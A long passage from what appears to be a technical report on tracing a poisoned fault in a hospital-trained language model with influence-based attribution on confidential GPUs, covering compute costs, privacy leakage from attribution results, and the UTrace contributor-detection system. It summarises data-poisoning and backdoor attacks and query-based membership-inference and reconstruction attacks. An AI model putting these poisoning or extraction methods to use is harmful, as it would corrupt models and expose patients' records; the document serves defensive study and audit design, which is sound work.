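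Much of the remaining difference comes from software. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34% to 39% with a standard inference program, and under 1% with a modified program on another model. Every command the processor sends to a protected GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a program that generates text may send nearly 200 commands for each step. The modified program bundles the commands and copies results in the background. One early run also overstated the loss on a job, at 16% instead of 2%, because earlier work had left the GPU in a bad state and nobody had rebooted it.

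Computing gradients for training records should slow down less than inference, because each command processes thousands of tokens at once. If a program sends 5,000 commands for a batch that takes one second, the extra delay would be 60 milliseconds, or 6%. At the 31 microseconds per command that Asad and Grunseid measured with eight protected GPUs, it would be 16%. These estimates are close to the slowdown measured in training.

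An academic test of training gave much worse results. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a setup in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model, trains on its own examples and then combines its gradients with those of the other GPUs. With four GPUs, the average training step took 8.68 times as long with protection as without it. For GPT-2-XL, the largest model tested, a step took 41.6 times as long with four GPUs and 81.8 times as long with eight.

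To combine gradients, the program splits them into chunks and passes each chunk around a ring of GPUs. With n GPUs and k rounds of exchange per training step, each GPU performs 4 × k × (n − 1) encryption and authentication operations. GPT-2-XL needed 142 rounds, so each of four GPUs performed 1,704 operations per step. Sending fewer, larger chunks reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times. In another setup, where each of two GPUs stored only part of the model, training took 21% longer.

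The hospitals are unlikely to see a figure close to 41.6-fold on a B200. Nvidia had not released the software that this kind of training needed on protected H100s, so the team wrote its own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. It checked them against a real confidential GPU only for single-GPU training. It also trained GPT-2-XL on one example per GPU at a time, so the GPUs did very little calculation for each round of encryption. The B200 tests used a much larger model and Nvidia's own encryption between GPUs. Still, the academic results show that the hospitals could lose far more than 13% if their engineers kept settings designed for unprotected machines.

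### Searching a gradient index

An influence search has to read the stored gradients of every record. Li and colleagues measured how much space the gradients take up and how long a batch of 1,000 queries takes on an ordinary server with a fast disk. The last column repeats the scores from their one-step test to show how much a larger index improves them.

| Model and records | Method | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | One-step test |
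|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | Representation similarity | 17 GiB | 7 s | 0.14% |
| | LoRIF, smaller index | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50% |
| | LoRIF, larger index | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99% |
| | LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55% |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million | LoRIF, smaller index | 334 GiB | 223 s | 0.26% |
| | LoRIF, larger index | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.39% |
| | LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.18% |

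An index grows in proportion to the number of records. A GiB is about 1.07 GB, so the two LoRIF indexes for the 70-billion-weight model would take about 94 GB and 377 GB for the hospitals' million records. Moving them over one encrypted link to a GPU would take about 9 and 38 seconds at 10 GB per second, or about 27 and 108 seconds at 3.5 GB per second. These estimates combine storage measured on an ordinary server with link speeds measured on a protected one. They leave out the time to read the index from disk and decrypt it.

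The encrypted link is unlikely to be the slowest part of the search. Li and colleagues' server processed the 70-billion-weight indexes at about 1.7 GB per second, including disk reads and arithmetic, which is slower than either figure for the link. At that rate, a million records would take roughly one to four minutes. Unsealing the index should add less than half a minute, since Asad and Grunseid found that one processor core can handle almost 14 GB per second, and several cores could share the work. The main uncertainty is how quickly a confidential virtual machine reads from disk, which they did not measure.

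An investigator with several rounds of questions could load the index into GPU memory once and keep it there for later queries. The larger index would fit on three B200s. Asking fewer questions does not reduce the work proportionally, because even a single query has to be compared with every record.

### Building the index

Most of the work of building the index is computing a gradient for every record, and the amount of arithmetic depends on the number of weights and tokens. Computing the loss takes about two operations per weight for each token, and working backwards through the layers takes about two more. Ordinary training needs a further two to build the full gradient of every weight, which LoRIF never does. The total is therefore roughly

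operations = 4 × weights × tokens

For a 70-billion-weight model and the hospitals' 500 million tokens, that comes to 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. An H200 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs 400 trillion operations per second, so the pass would take 97 GPU-hours, or about 49 hours on two GPUs. A 7-billion-weight model would take about 10 GPU-hours.

An appendix to Li and colleagues' paper gives preprocessing times that provide a test of the same formula. They cut each of Apertus-70B's 3.8 million records to at most 512 tokens and used two H200s. If every record reached that length, the formula predicts 189 hours, and the work took 186 to 200. For OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million records of up to 1,024 tokens on one H200, the formula predicts 44 hours, but the work took 68 to 72. The formula leaves out steps such as shrinking the gradients and writing them to disk, which take a larger share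 of the time when the model is small.

Liu and colleagues provide a second check with their *dattri-LLM* library. On four H200s, it processed 512-token sequences at 84 to 92 per second for a 7-billion-weight model with a curvature correction, so a million records would take 12 to 13 GPU-hours. For a 72-billion-weight model, the rate was 7.2 to 8.6 sequences per second, depending on the method, or about 130 to 155 GPU-hours for a million records. These rates come from short runs of 512 sequences, so a long job might run faster or slower.

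Together, these results suggest the work would take 10 to 33 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 97 to 155 for the larger one on unprotected H200s. The upper figure for the smaller model assumes that Li and colleagues' records were much shorter than their limit. LoRIF's curvature estimate would add at most about an hour for either model.

### What each method would cost the hospitals

The table below compares the methods on one machine with eight protected B200s. The times are estimates for one million records of 500 tokens each, assuming that each GPU performs 550 trillion operations per second, as in Asad and Grunseid's protected bf16 run. At that rate, the eight GPUs match 11 H200s running at the speed assumed above. The retraining rows also assume that the hospitals fine-tune every weight and go through the data once.

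| Method | One-time preparation, 7 billion weights | One-time preparation, 70 billion weights | Sealed index | Each investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase search | About a minute, without a GPU | The same | 3 GB | Under a second |
| Fingerprint search | Half an hour | 4 to 5 hours | 8 GB or 16 GB | Seconds |
| Influence scores with LoRIF | 1 to 4 hours | 9 to 15 hours | 40 to 316 GB, or 94 to 377 GB | Up to about 4 minutes for 1,000 queries |
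| One retraining run | None | None | None | 1.3 hours, or 13 hours |
| Removing each hospital in turn | None | None | None | 12 hours, or 5 days |

Where a cell gives two figures, the second is for the larger model. The fingerprint row assumes one final internal state per record, as in Li and colleagues' similarity test. The phrase-search times assume the speed of an ordinary machine.

Searches using influence scores are fast, but preparing the index takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic of one retraining run, which limits the time saved in a single investigation. An investigator who already suspects one hospital could retrain without its data in about the same time and get a direct answer. The index is worth building when there are many suspects or when the hospitals expect further faults in the same model. It also has an advantage if the model was trained on several passes through the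 data, because three passes would triple the arithmetic for retraining but leave the arithmetic for the index unchanged.

Repeated tests for small effects take much more machine time. The 88 runs needed to tell a 10-point drop from chance would occupy one machine for about 44 days with the larger model. Ten machines could finish in less than a week. Testing each retrained model adds little time. If a letter averages 500 tokens, the 400 test letters contain about 200,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues' protected H100, running a 7-billion-weight model, would have written that many in under three minutes.

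At an assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour, preparing the larger model's influence index would cost $360 to $600, and removing each hospital's data in turn would cost about $4,800. Ten hospitals facing a fault that endangers patients could afford either. Protection accounts for a modest part of the cost, since the ten removal runs would take about 119 hours with it and 104 without.

### Larger models and pretraining data

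These estimates hold only if the work fits on one machine. At 16 bytes per weight, eight B200s run out of memory at about 90 billion weights, before storing any intermediate results. The hospitals could fine-tune a larger model by training only an adapter, since the frozen weights need no gradients or optimiser averages. At two bytes per frozen weight, a model with several hundred billion weights might fit.

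Training all the weights of such a model would take several machines, and confidential mode makes communication between them harder. In an ordinary cluster, a network card can copy data directly to and from GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to its machine's processor, across the network to the other machine's processor, and then to the other GPU. On both machines, the transfer between GPU and processor uses the slow encrypted link. They did not measure the effect on training.

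Suppose two machines each train a copy of a 70-billion-weight model on half of every batch and then combine their gradients. The gradients take up 140 GB, so each of a machine's eight GPUs has to send 17.5 GB and receive the same amount. At 10 GB per second, this adds about 1.8 seconds to each training step if the GPUs can send and receive at the same time, and 3.5 seconds if they can't. At the lower speed, it could add as much as 10 seconds. For comparison, a protected step took 15.8 seconds in the 41-billion-weight test. These estimates are rough and ignore delays in the network and in the processors' own encryption, which Lee and colleagues expect to be a major bottleneck in GPU clusters.

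The attribution methods need less communication. Each machine can compute gradients for its own share of the records, write its own part of the index and search that part later. If the model fits on one machine, the investigator can use as many machines as are available without connecting their GPUs.

Pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns language, are a problem because of their size. A 70-billion-weight model might be pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, 30,000 times as many as the hospitals have. With the data split into records of 512 tokens, its LoRIF index would take between 2.8 and 11 petabytes (millions of gigabytes). Computing the gradients would take 8,000 protected B200s about 11 days, and retraining the model once would take them nearly 17. A phrase-search index would be much smaller, at about 105 terabytes, because it takes seven bytes per token.

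Li and colleagues tested their large models only on fine-tuning data and left pretraining for future work. The hospitals don't need to work at pretraining scale if the fault comes from their own records. If the general-purpose model had the fault before fine-tuning, they would have to search someone else's pretraining data to find the source, and they may not have access to it.

Newer hardware may make protected clusters faster. A standard called TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine bring devices such as GPUs and network cards inside its protected region, so they can exchange data without routing it through the processors. Intel and AMD have designed support for such connections. However, Schambach and colleagues report that Nvidia does not yet support them on its confidential GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid report the same for the B200 system they tested.

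## What does an attribution result reveal about the hidden data?

Tracing the fault on protected hardware is practical for the hospitals, but the protection ends when the result leaves the enclave. The investigator must be able to read the result, and anyone who reads it can compare it with what they already know about a patient.

### Five possible answers

The hospitals could approve programs that release very different amounts of information. The table lists five kinds of result, from least to most revealing, and the most bits each can carry. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

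| Result | Example | Most it can carry | What it may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The fault came from the hospitals' data | 1 bit | Whether one known record is in the pool |
| A contributor's name | Hospital 7 | 3.3 bits | Which hospital treated a patient |
| Contributor scores | Ten totals, one per hospital | 320 bits | Which hospitals treat which kinds of patient |
| Record numbers with scores | The 250 highest-scoring records | About 13,000 bits | Which records are unusual, and which recur across queries |
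| Record contents | The text of those 250 records | About 4 million bits | Everything in the records |

The estimates assume 32 bits for a score, 20 for a record number and 500 four-byte tokens for a record. They are upper limits. For example, if the investigator is already 90% sure that Hospital 7 is responsible and suspects the other nine equally, the hospital's name carries only about 0.8 bits on average.

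The number of bits disclosed is also a poor measure of harm, because one bit can reveal that a particular patient is in the pool. An investigator could submit that patient's letter and ask whether any record scores above some threshold. The hospitals therefore have to control which queries investigators can submit, as well as the results they receive.

An attribution result that lists only record numbers can still reveal facts about a person. The number 481,223 identifies nobody by itself, but if that record ranks highly for both a letter about a kidney transplant and a letter about a lighthouse keeper, the investigator has probably learned two facts about one patient without opening the record.

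### Using a record to find itself

Training on a record usually lowers the model's loss on that same record, so a record tends to have a high influence score when the query is the record itself. This is its self-influence:

self-influence = g(record) · H⁻¹ g(record)

In the earlier example with two weights, records A, B and C had gradients of (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, −2). Submitting each of them as the query gives these scores:

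| Query | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| C | 0.3 | −4 | 4.1 |

Each record in the example scores highest when it is the query. An attacker who has a copy of a record can therefore test whether it is in the hidden data by submitting it and checking whether one score stands out. The attack can fail when another record has a larger gradient in the same direction. A record with the gradient (6, 0) would score 1.8 when the query is A, twice A's own score.

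Some of the other methods make this attack more reliable. GAS ignores the length of gradients, which helps an investigator find poisoned records. It also means that a record matches itself perfectly at every checkpoint, which helps an attacker confirm that a known record is in the hidden data. A fingerprint search helps the attacker in the same way, because a record's distance from itself is zero.

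A phrase search can disclose words that the attacker doesn't know. After finding a match for "Mrs Okafor was admitted with", the attacker could try likely next words until one matched, then repeat the process with the longer phrase.

Someone who already has a patient's complete letter may learn little by confirming that it is in the pool. The confirmation matters more if everyone in the pool has the same illness, or if the result also includes the name of a hospital that isn't in the letter.

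### What influential records exposed in 2019

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) measured how often this attack works when a system explains its predictions by showing the most influential training records. They used logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, and calculated each record's exact influence by retraining without it. They then submitted every training record as a query and checked whether the system returned it.

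| Training data | Records | Returned in the top 1 | Returned in the top 5 | Returned in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 2,000 | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Census records | 2,000 | 10% | 21% | 28% |

Showing five records per query exposed about a quarter of the photographs and nearly two thirds of the hospital records. The attacker could be certain of each match because the system displayed the record itself. The top score would have been weaker evidence, since members and non-members had similarly distributed scores.

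Unusual people were often more exposed. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital data, or about four records, and the system always returned their records in the top five. But rarity alone did not always expose people. Only 1% of the census records of people under 20 appeared in their own top five, probably because the model could easily predict their low incomes.

The share of exposed records fell slowly as the training set grew, but the number exposed rose. It is hard to extrapolate from 2,000 records and a simple classifier to a million records and a language model. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to release record contents in answer to queries the investigator can choose freely.

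### Reconstructing the training set

Shokri and colleagues also tried to recover records that the attacker did not have to begin with:

1. The attacker submits a random input and receives the most influential training record, along with its influence.
2. The attacker submits nearby inputs to work out how that record's influence changes from one input to another.
3. The attacker calculates which inputs the record does not influence at all, and chooses the next query from among them. A different record must then come first.

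Each round leaves fewer inputs to choose from, so the number of records the attack can recover depends on how many features (separate numbers) describe each record. The attack recovered 99.4% of the photographs, which had 2,048 features each, more than the number of photographs. It recovered 4.0% of the hospital records (about 81), which had 127 features each, and 4.6% of the census records, which had 104.

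The attack needs the contents of the top record, its exact influence, the model's predictions and many queries. At one query per feature for each record, recovering the photographs would have taken about 3.7 million queries. The attack also relies on the simple formula for logistic regression, so it would not work unchanged on a language model.

A simpler attack, which submits each recovered record as the next query, stalled because many records never appeared in any other record's top five. This was true of 727 of the 2,000 hospital records.

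### Influence as a measure of exposure

Later work examined whether influence indicates which records are most vulnerable to membership inference. *SHAPR* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2021) proposed measuring a record's risk by how much it improves the model's accuracy on new data. *WaKA* (Mesana, Bénesse and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks correlated more strongly with a record's effect on the prediction for that same record. *WaKA* studied nearest-neighbour classifiers, so its finding is only indirect evidence about language models, but it suggests that a record's score against the doctor's faulty letter should disclose less about the record than its score against itself. The program can't safely prevent users from scoring a record against itself by refusing queries that match a training record, because a refusal would confirm the match.

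Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, explain why some records are more exposed than others. For a model that fits a straight line to data, self-influence works out as

self-influence = 2 × (error on the record)² × leverage

where leverage measures how unusual the record's inputs are. A record with three times the error and twice the leverage has 18 times the self-influence. This fits the 2019 results, in which a rare record that the model predicted easily was fairly safe.

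To test the idea on neural networks, the researchers trained 200 models for each dataset and identified the 1% of records most vulnerable to attack. They then counted how many of these were among the 5% with the highest self-influence in a single model, calculated from the last layer only. A random 5% of records would include about 5% of the vulnerable ones. The high-scoring group included 62% for a small photograph classifier and 87% for blood-cell images. For a fully fine-tuned text classifier, it included 29%, hardly more than the 28% found by selecting records with high loss. High scores may therefore be a weaker sign of risk for the hospitals' letters than for images.

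A list of the most influential records may contain a disproportionate number of patients with rare conditions or unexpected treatments, who are also the easiest to recognise.

### Highest scores and totals

*Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) attacked systems that use private images to choose public ones for training. In one system, each public image's score is its similarity to the closest private image. The attacker has a list of candidate private images and calculates which candidate would produce each score. The attack exposed every private image that determined at least one score.

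A second system averages gradient-based scores over all the private images. Attacks on it did little better than chance when the private set was large. But with only 1,000 private images, an attack identified all of them while wrongly flagging 1% of images outside the set.

The hospitals' program scores the private records themselves, but the same reasoning applies. A hospital's highest score comes from one patient's record, while its total adds up 100,000 scores, so the total is usually safer to release. However, it is less useful for finding a few poisoned records.

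### Which hospital treated the patient?

An attribution result that identifies a contributor can link a patient to a hospital. In *Source Inference Attacks*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this risk in federated learning, where a server can see each participant's model. Their example is a group of hospitals training a model to diagnose COVID-19. Membership inference might show that someone took a test, and the name of the hospital could expose that person to discrimination if the hospital is in a high-risk area.

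In this attack, the server measures the loss of each participant's model on the known record and chooses the participant whose model has the lowest loss. The attack identified the correct participant up to 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It worked best when the models had overfitted, meaning they had learned details of their participants' data that did not apply elsewhere. Overfitting happened mainly when the participants had different kinds of data.

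This attack does not work on the hospitals' pooled model, because there are no separate hospital models to compare. But the attribution test for duplicated poison trains a separate model on each hospital's data. If the program reported each model's loss on a letter the investigator chose, the investigator could run the same attack. Testing the models only on the 200 invented patients would greatly reduce the risk.

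The name does not always add much. If the patient lives next to Hospital 7, the investigator might already be 70% sure of the answer, so getting "Hospital 7" back would add about half a bit of information. The same answer would reveal far more about a patient who had travelled a long way to Hospital 7 for specialist treatment.

### When a similar record gives a false match

A high score does not prove that the exact record is in the pool, because a very similar one could produce the same score. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (September 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead an attack that uses only the model. They found 200 news articles with near-duplicates, such as versions of the same story on several sites, and fine-tuned 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on different selections of articles.

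The attack was set to wrongly report at most 1% of absent articles as present, assuming that the training data contained no near-duplicates of them. When the training data did contain a near-duplicate of an absent article, the attack wrongly reported the article as present 99.7% of the time.

When near-duplicates are present, these errors make a match almost useless as evidence that the exact record was in the training data. Without near-duplicates, a positive result was about 62 times as likely for an article in the training data as for one outside it. An investigator who initially put the chance that an article was included at 1% could raise it to about 39% after a positive result. When the training data contained a near-duplicate whether or not it contained the article itself, the ratio fell to 1, so the estimate would stay at 1%.

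The team removed near-duplicates, defined as articles whose overlap in wording exceeded a threshold, and retrained the model. Articles just below the threshold still caused false matches in 92% to 99% of cases, at a setting meant to allow 5%. Paraphrases with few words in common caused false matches in 10% of cases. An attacker who knows the facts of a patient's case but not the wording of the letter would therefore often fail with this kind of attack, though paraphrases had more effect after heavier fine-tuning.

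Discharge letters contain many near-duplicates. A clinic may use one template for hundreds of patients, and a patient with a chronic illness may receive almost the same letter after every stay. The consequences depend on what the similar records have in common:

- If they share only a template, the attacker may wrongly conclude that a patient is in the pool.
- If they concern the same patient, the attacker is wrong about the letter but right about the person.
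- If two hospitals treated the patient and copied the same summary, a high score may point to either one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that an attack on the model alone can support a claim that similar content was in the training data, but not a claim that the exact record was. They did not test influence scores, but these are likely to confuse exact records with near-duplicates too, because near-duplicates have similar gradients. A program inside the enclave can check for an exact match by comparing hashes, but reporting a match to the investigator would confirm with certainty that the record was in the training data.

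### How answers add up

Naming one of ten hospitals reveals at most 3.3 bits, or 3.5 if the program can also report that it found no culprit. Six names can, in principle, distinguish a million possibilities, which is enough to single out one record in the pool. If a good language model leaves about three bits of uncertainty per token, a 500-token letter contains about 1,500 bits, and conveying it would take at least 450 names. An attacker would probably need many more queries than these minimums, because it is hard to design queries that divide the possibilities so evenly.

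Even yes-or-no answers can disclose a lot when there are many of them. In one of Wahdany and colleagues' attacks, the attacker saw only whether the system had selected each of 12.8 million public images. When the system based each choice on the closest private image, the attack recovered every private image that had affected the selection. The attacker could only guess about the many private images that had no effect, which included 98% of a set of medical images.

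Exact influence scores reveal much more. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate a query's gradient, so each exact score gives one equation about the record's stored gradient. If a compressed gradient had 100,000 numbers, 100,000 suitable queries would in principle be enough to solve for all of them. At four minutes per 1,000 queries, this would take less than seven hours. The attacker could then try to reconstruct the record's text from the gradient.

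Comparing two answers can expose a single patient even if each answer covers thousands of patients. Suppose a patient asks for erasure, and the program removes their record from Hospital 3's part of the gradient index. If the investigator then repeats an old query and nothing else has changed, the difference between Hospital 3's old and new totals equals that patient's score.

A limit on queries therefore has to cover the whole life of the index and everyone who might share answers. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) makes a similar point about contributors who pool their scores, and cites a 2003 result by Dinur and Nissim that releasing too many statistics too accurately destroys privacy.

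### The same answer in different hands

The developer already has the model's weights, which make it easier to design queries that reveal information about the hidden data. To repair the model, the developer needs only the name of the hospital to leave out, or confirmation that a program in the enclave has removed the bad records. It doesn't need individual patients' scores.

The accused hospital has the best reason to see the details, because it must be able to challenge the finding. It can check record numbers against its own files without learning any new patient's identity. But if the hospital planted the records, the details could help it avoid detection next time. In *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) warn that a privacy guarantee for giving a record's score to its owner does not generally cover giving all the scores to an analyst.

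Even an owner's own scores depend on other people's data. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* demonstrates an attack in which a contributor adds a copy of a known record and asks for its value. If the original is already in the pool, the credit is split between the two, which lowers the copy's value. On some datasets, the attack ranked a record in the pool as more likely to be a member than a record outside it more than 70% of the time. The pools held only 200 records, and a single copy would probably have much less effect in a pool of a million.

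The other nine hospitals mainly need to know whether the investigation cleared them. But if the program published a total score for the whole pool and separately gave each hospital its own score, the nine could add up their scores and subtract the sum from the total to find the tenth's.

The public may need to know that the model was unsafe and that someone has fixed it. But naming Hospital 7 could unfairly alarm its patients if an intruder or a faulty template caused the problem, and publishing the doctor's letter as evidence would expose the patient it describes. Withholding the name may not keep it secret. If the developer retrains without Hospital 7's data and the new model no longer uses its distinctive phrases, people who have used both versions could work out which hospital is missing.

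### What the model already gives away

The leakage due to attribution is only the information that people couldn't already get from the model. The usual attack on a model alone is the likelihood ratio attack, which *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes along with several alternatives. The attacker trains many models, some with a known record and some without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's confidence on that record. The attacker then checks which curve better fits the released model's confidence.

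This can work very well on a fine-tuned language model. In the news experiment, when no near-duplicates were present, the attack distinguished models trained with an article from models trained without it about 99.5% of the time. An attacker with access to the hospitals' model might therefore be able to confirm some records without any attribution result. But the attacker would need a large collection of similar letters and about a week on an eight-GPU machine to train 128 comparison models, each with 7 billion weights, on a full-size dataset. An influence query could give a similar answer in minutes.

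An attribution result probably adds most to what the pooled model already reveals when it names the hospital. The model might give clues, such as a local abbreviation in a letter, but it contains no record of who supplied what.

Before approving a program, the hospitals could measure how much more the attribution results reveal than the model alone. They would keep some letters out of the pool and have a test team try to tell these from the training letters, first with only the model and then with the attribution results as well. Both attempts should allow the same rate of held-out letters mistaken for training letters. If the team correctly identified 20% of the training letters the first time and 26% the second, attribution would account for the extra six percentage points. A similar test could measure how often the team correctly names the hospital a letter came from.

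The hospitals would need to repeat the test for each audience, because audiences differ in their access to the model. A hospital that has the weights can already attack the model directly. For a newspaper reader who cannot use the model, almost anything a published report discloses about a patient is a new leak. If the hospitals add noise during training to protect their patients, the model itself leaks less, and exact attribution scores could become the main source of leakage.

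## Can a report name a contributor without exposing records?

A hospital's name is enough for the developer to repair the model, and *UTrace* presents a system that reports only on contributors. The system scores every record internally, combines each contributor's record scores into one, and outputs a ranking of contributors and a list of those it flags. It withholds the record scores because they could help someone carry out membership inference.

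### From record scores to a hospital's score

The system builds on GAS, Hammoudeh and Lowd's method of comparing the directions of gradients at several checkpoints. It measures direction with the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It weights each checkpoint by the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps at that point:

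record's score = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × cosine similarity of g(record) and g(query)

Averaging records' scores, the obvious way to score a hospital, hides rare poison. Suppose Hospital 7 has 100,000 records, 250 of them poisoned. If its clean records score 0.010 on average and its poisoned ones score 0.600, its average is (99,750 × 0.010 + 250 × 0.600) / 100,000, or about 0.0115. Hospital 4 has no poison, but its average is slightly higher because it treats many healthy patients whose letters rightly contain no warning.

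| | Average of all 100,000 scores | Highest single score | Average of the 32 highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4, clean | 0.0140 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Hospital 7, poisoned | 0.0115 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Hospital 4 has the highest overall average. It also has the highest single score, because one unusual letter happens to match the query closely. Hospital 7 ranks first only when each hospital's 32 highest scores are averaged. *UTrace* therefore averages each contributor's k highest scores, with k set to 32 for images and film reviews and 128 for malware.

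This choice means one patient's letter can supply 1/32 of the hospital's score instead of 1/100,000, so releasing the exact score would risk revealing more about that patient than releasing a plain average would. Releasing only the hospital's name avoids most of that risk.

To save space, the system uses gradients from only the last one or two layers and multiplies each by a random matrix to get a sketch of 8 or 64 numbers. It draws a new matrix at each of the 20 to 50 checkpoints so that one bad matrix can't distort every comparison. A later investigation needs only the sketches and the saved checkpoints, so contributors don't have to supply their data again. Copies of the same poison in several contributors' data also don't hide one another's influence, as they can when a program retrains without one contributor.

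To set the accusation threshold, the researchers trained models on clean data and scored the contributors against those models' ordinary mistakes. They chose a threshold at which only 0.1% of these scores would lead to an accusation.

### How often it names the right contributor

*UTrace* tested ten attacks on four datasets: photographs, pictures of clothing, film reviews and descriptions of software files that might be malware. Most tests had ten contributors with similar mixes of data. One to four of them were guilty and split a fixed amount of poison between them. The table gives the share of guilty contributors that the system accused in the main tests on three of the datasets.

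| Data | How the attack works | One guilty contributor | Four guilty contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Stamped images with wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| | Wrong labels on a group of similar images | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| | Subtly altered images with correct labels, aimed at one picture | 50.0% | 0% |
| | Subtly altered images with correct labels, activated by a trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% |
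| Film reviews | Odd pairs of letters | 82.8% | 33.6% |
| | Biblical style | 100% | 85.2% |
| | A particular sentence structure | 100% | 59.0% |
| | A fixed sentence | 100% | 81.3% |
| Software files | A pattern in randomly chosen features | 32.8% | 1.6% |
| | A pattern in features the model relies on | 100% | 98.4% |

The test with the fixed sentence most closely matches the hospitals' odd phrase, and in it the system always found a single guilty contributor. Among the photograph attacks, the system did worst on poison with correct labels, which looks most like honest data. For software files, by contrast, it nearly always caught the attack with correct labels, which used features the model relies on, and usually missed the one with wrong labels, which used random features.

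The system rarely accused innocent contributors; with ten contributors, the highest rate in any test was 0.16%. Together with the detection rates, this implies a precision (the share of accusations that are correct) of at least 97% in every such test that produced accusations. Precision would be much lower in practice, because every query in these tests came from a real attack. Suppose doctors report 1,000 faulty letters and poison caused ten of them. If the system finds the guilty hospital in 95% of those ten cases, it makes 9.5 correct accusations on average. For each of the other 990 letters, ten innocent hospitals each have a 0.1% chance of being accused, which adds an average of 9.9 false accusations. About half the accusations would then be wrong, so the investigator should first check that the fault depends on a trigger.

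The rankings were more reliable than the accusations based on a threshold. In three of the four film-review attacks, every guilty contributor ranked above every innocent one, even when there were four guilty contributors and the threshold missed up to 41% of them. The hospitals could use the ranking to decide whose data to test first. The test would be to train a model on that hospital's data alone. The ranking can't support an accusation by itself, because some hospital will always rank first even if none is guilty.

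The best value of k also depends on the attack, which the investigator may not know. For stamped photographs with four guilty contributors, raising k from 32 to 64 cut the detection rate from nearly 100% to under 40%, which is surprising because each guilty contributor held about 625 poisoned images. Mislabelled groups of images were easiest to detect at a k of 256. For stamped photographs, the system also found a smaller share of the guilty contributors when there were more of them. It found 89% when two of the 20 contributors were guilty, but only 43% when eight were.

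The hospitals' case would be harder in some ways. Poison made up 1% to 5% of the photographs but only 0.025% of the hospitals' pool. Each contributor had about 5,000 photographs, while a hospital has 100,000 letters, which gives it many more chances to have 32 innocent letters with high scores. *UTrace* also warns that evenly spaced checkpoints may miss the period when the model learns the backdoor, and that an attacker might design poison whose gradients don't align with the query's.

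### Moving the method into an enclave

*UTrace* runs under secure multi-party computation, which is slow. Preparing the sketches for the photograph classifier took 374 hours when all parties were assumed to follow the protocol, and 1,372 hours (about eight weeks) with protection against parties that cheat. These times are roughly half of Camel's.

| Time for one investigation | Local network | Simulated long-distance connection |
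|---|---|---|
| All parties follow the protocol | 44 to 48 seconds | 105 to 106 minutes |
| Protection against cheating | 187 to 217 seconds | 370 to 374 minutes |

The parties have to run the query through the model at each of 50 checkpoints, and they exchange messages throughout. With protection against cheating, each run takes 2.25 seconds on the local network and 6.8 minutes over the long-distance connection. The computation is the same on both networks, so communication accounts for nearly all of the six hours in the slowest case.

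An enclave could use the same scoring formula, top-k average, sketches and threshold with ordinary arithmetic, without the special protocols that the paper develops for square roots and sorting. Nobody appears to have tested this method inside an enclave.

With the film-review settings, which use 25 checkpoints and 64 numbers per sketch, the sketches for the hospitals' million records would take up 6.4 GB at four bytes per number. The checkpoints would take up about 350 GB for a model with 7 billion weights and 3.5 TB for one with 70 billion. Computing a last-layer gradient takes little more work than running the record through the model once. On the machine with eight protected B200s, doing this for every record at all 25 checkpoints would take about 11 hours for the smaller model and four and a half days for the larger one. Retraining without each hospital in turn would take about as long,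 but the hospitals could reuse the sketches for later faults.

Two parts of the method may not transfer well. The last layer of these classifiers scores at most ten labels, while a language model's last layer scores tens of thousands of tokens, and its gradients may not clearly reflect a missing warning. Setting the threshold also requires models trained on clean data, and the hospitals can't be sure which of their data are clean. They could use the deployed model's ordinary errors instead, but to estimate a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 with any confidence, they would need several thousand scores, or several hundred faulty letters each scored against all ten hospitals.

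### Why noise overwhelms influence scores

Withholding the record scores reduces leakage but does not guarantee a limit on it. Differential privacy could provide that guarantee. Most work on adding it to such scores concerns data valuation, which estimates how much each record contributes to a model, often so that a buyer can pay the record's owner. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* recommends using secure computation to hide the data from the server and differential privacy to limit what the scores reveal. A system such as *SecDVA* (2026) addresses the need to hide the data by valuing datasets under multi-party computation, even if some parties cheat.

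To make a result differentially private, a program usually adds noise in proportion to the result's sensitivity, the most it could change if someone altered one record. Fu and colleagues explain that this works badly for influence scores because their sensitivity has no fixed upper limit. The formula multiplies a record's gradient by the inverse of the curvature, and neither has a fixed upper limit. The inverse curvature can be enormous in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In the earlier example with two weights, record B had an influence score of 2 when the curvature along the second weight was 1. If that curvature were 0.001, the score would be 2,000.

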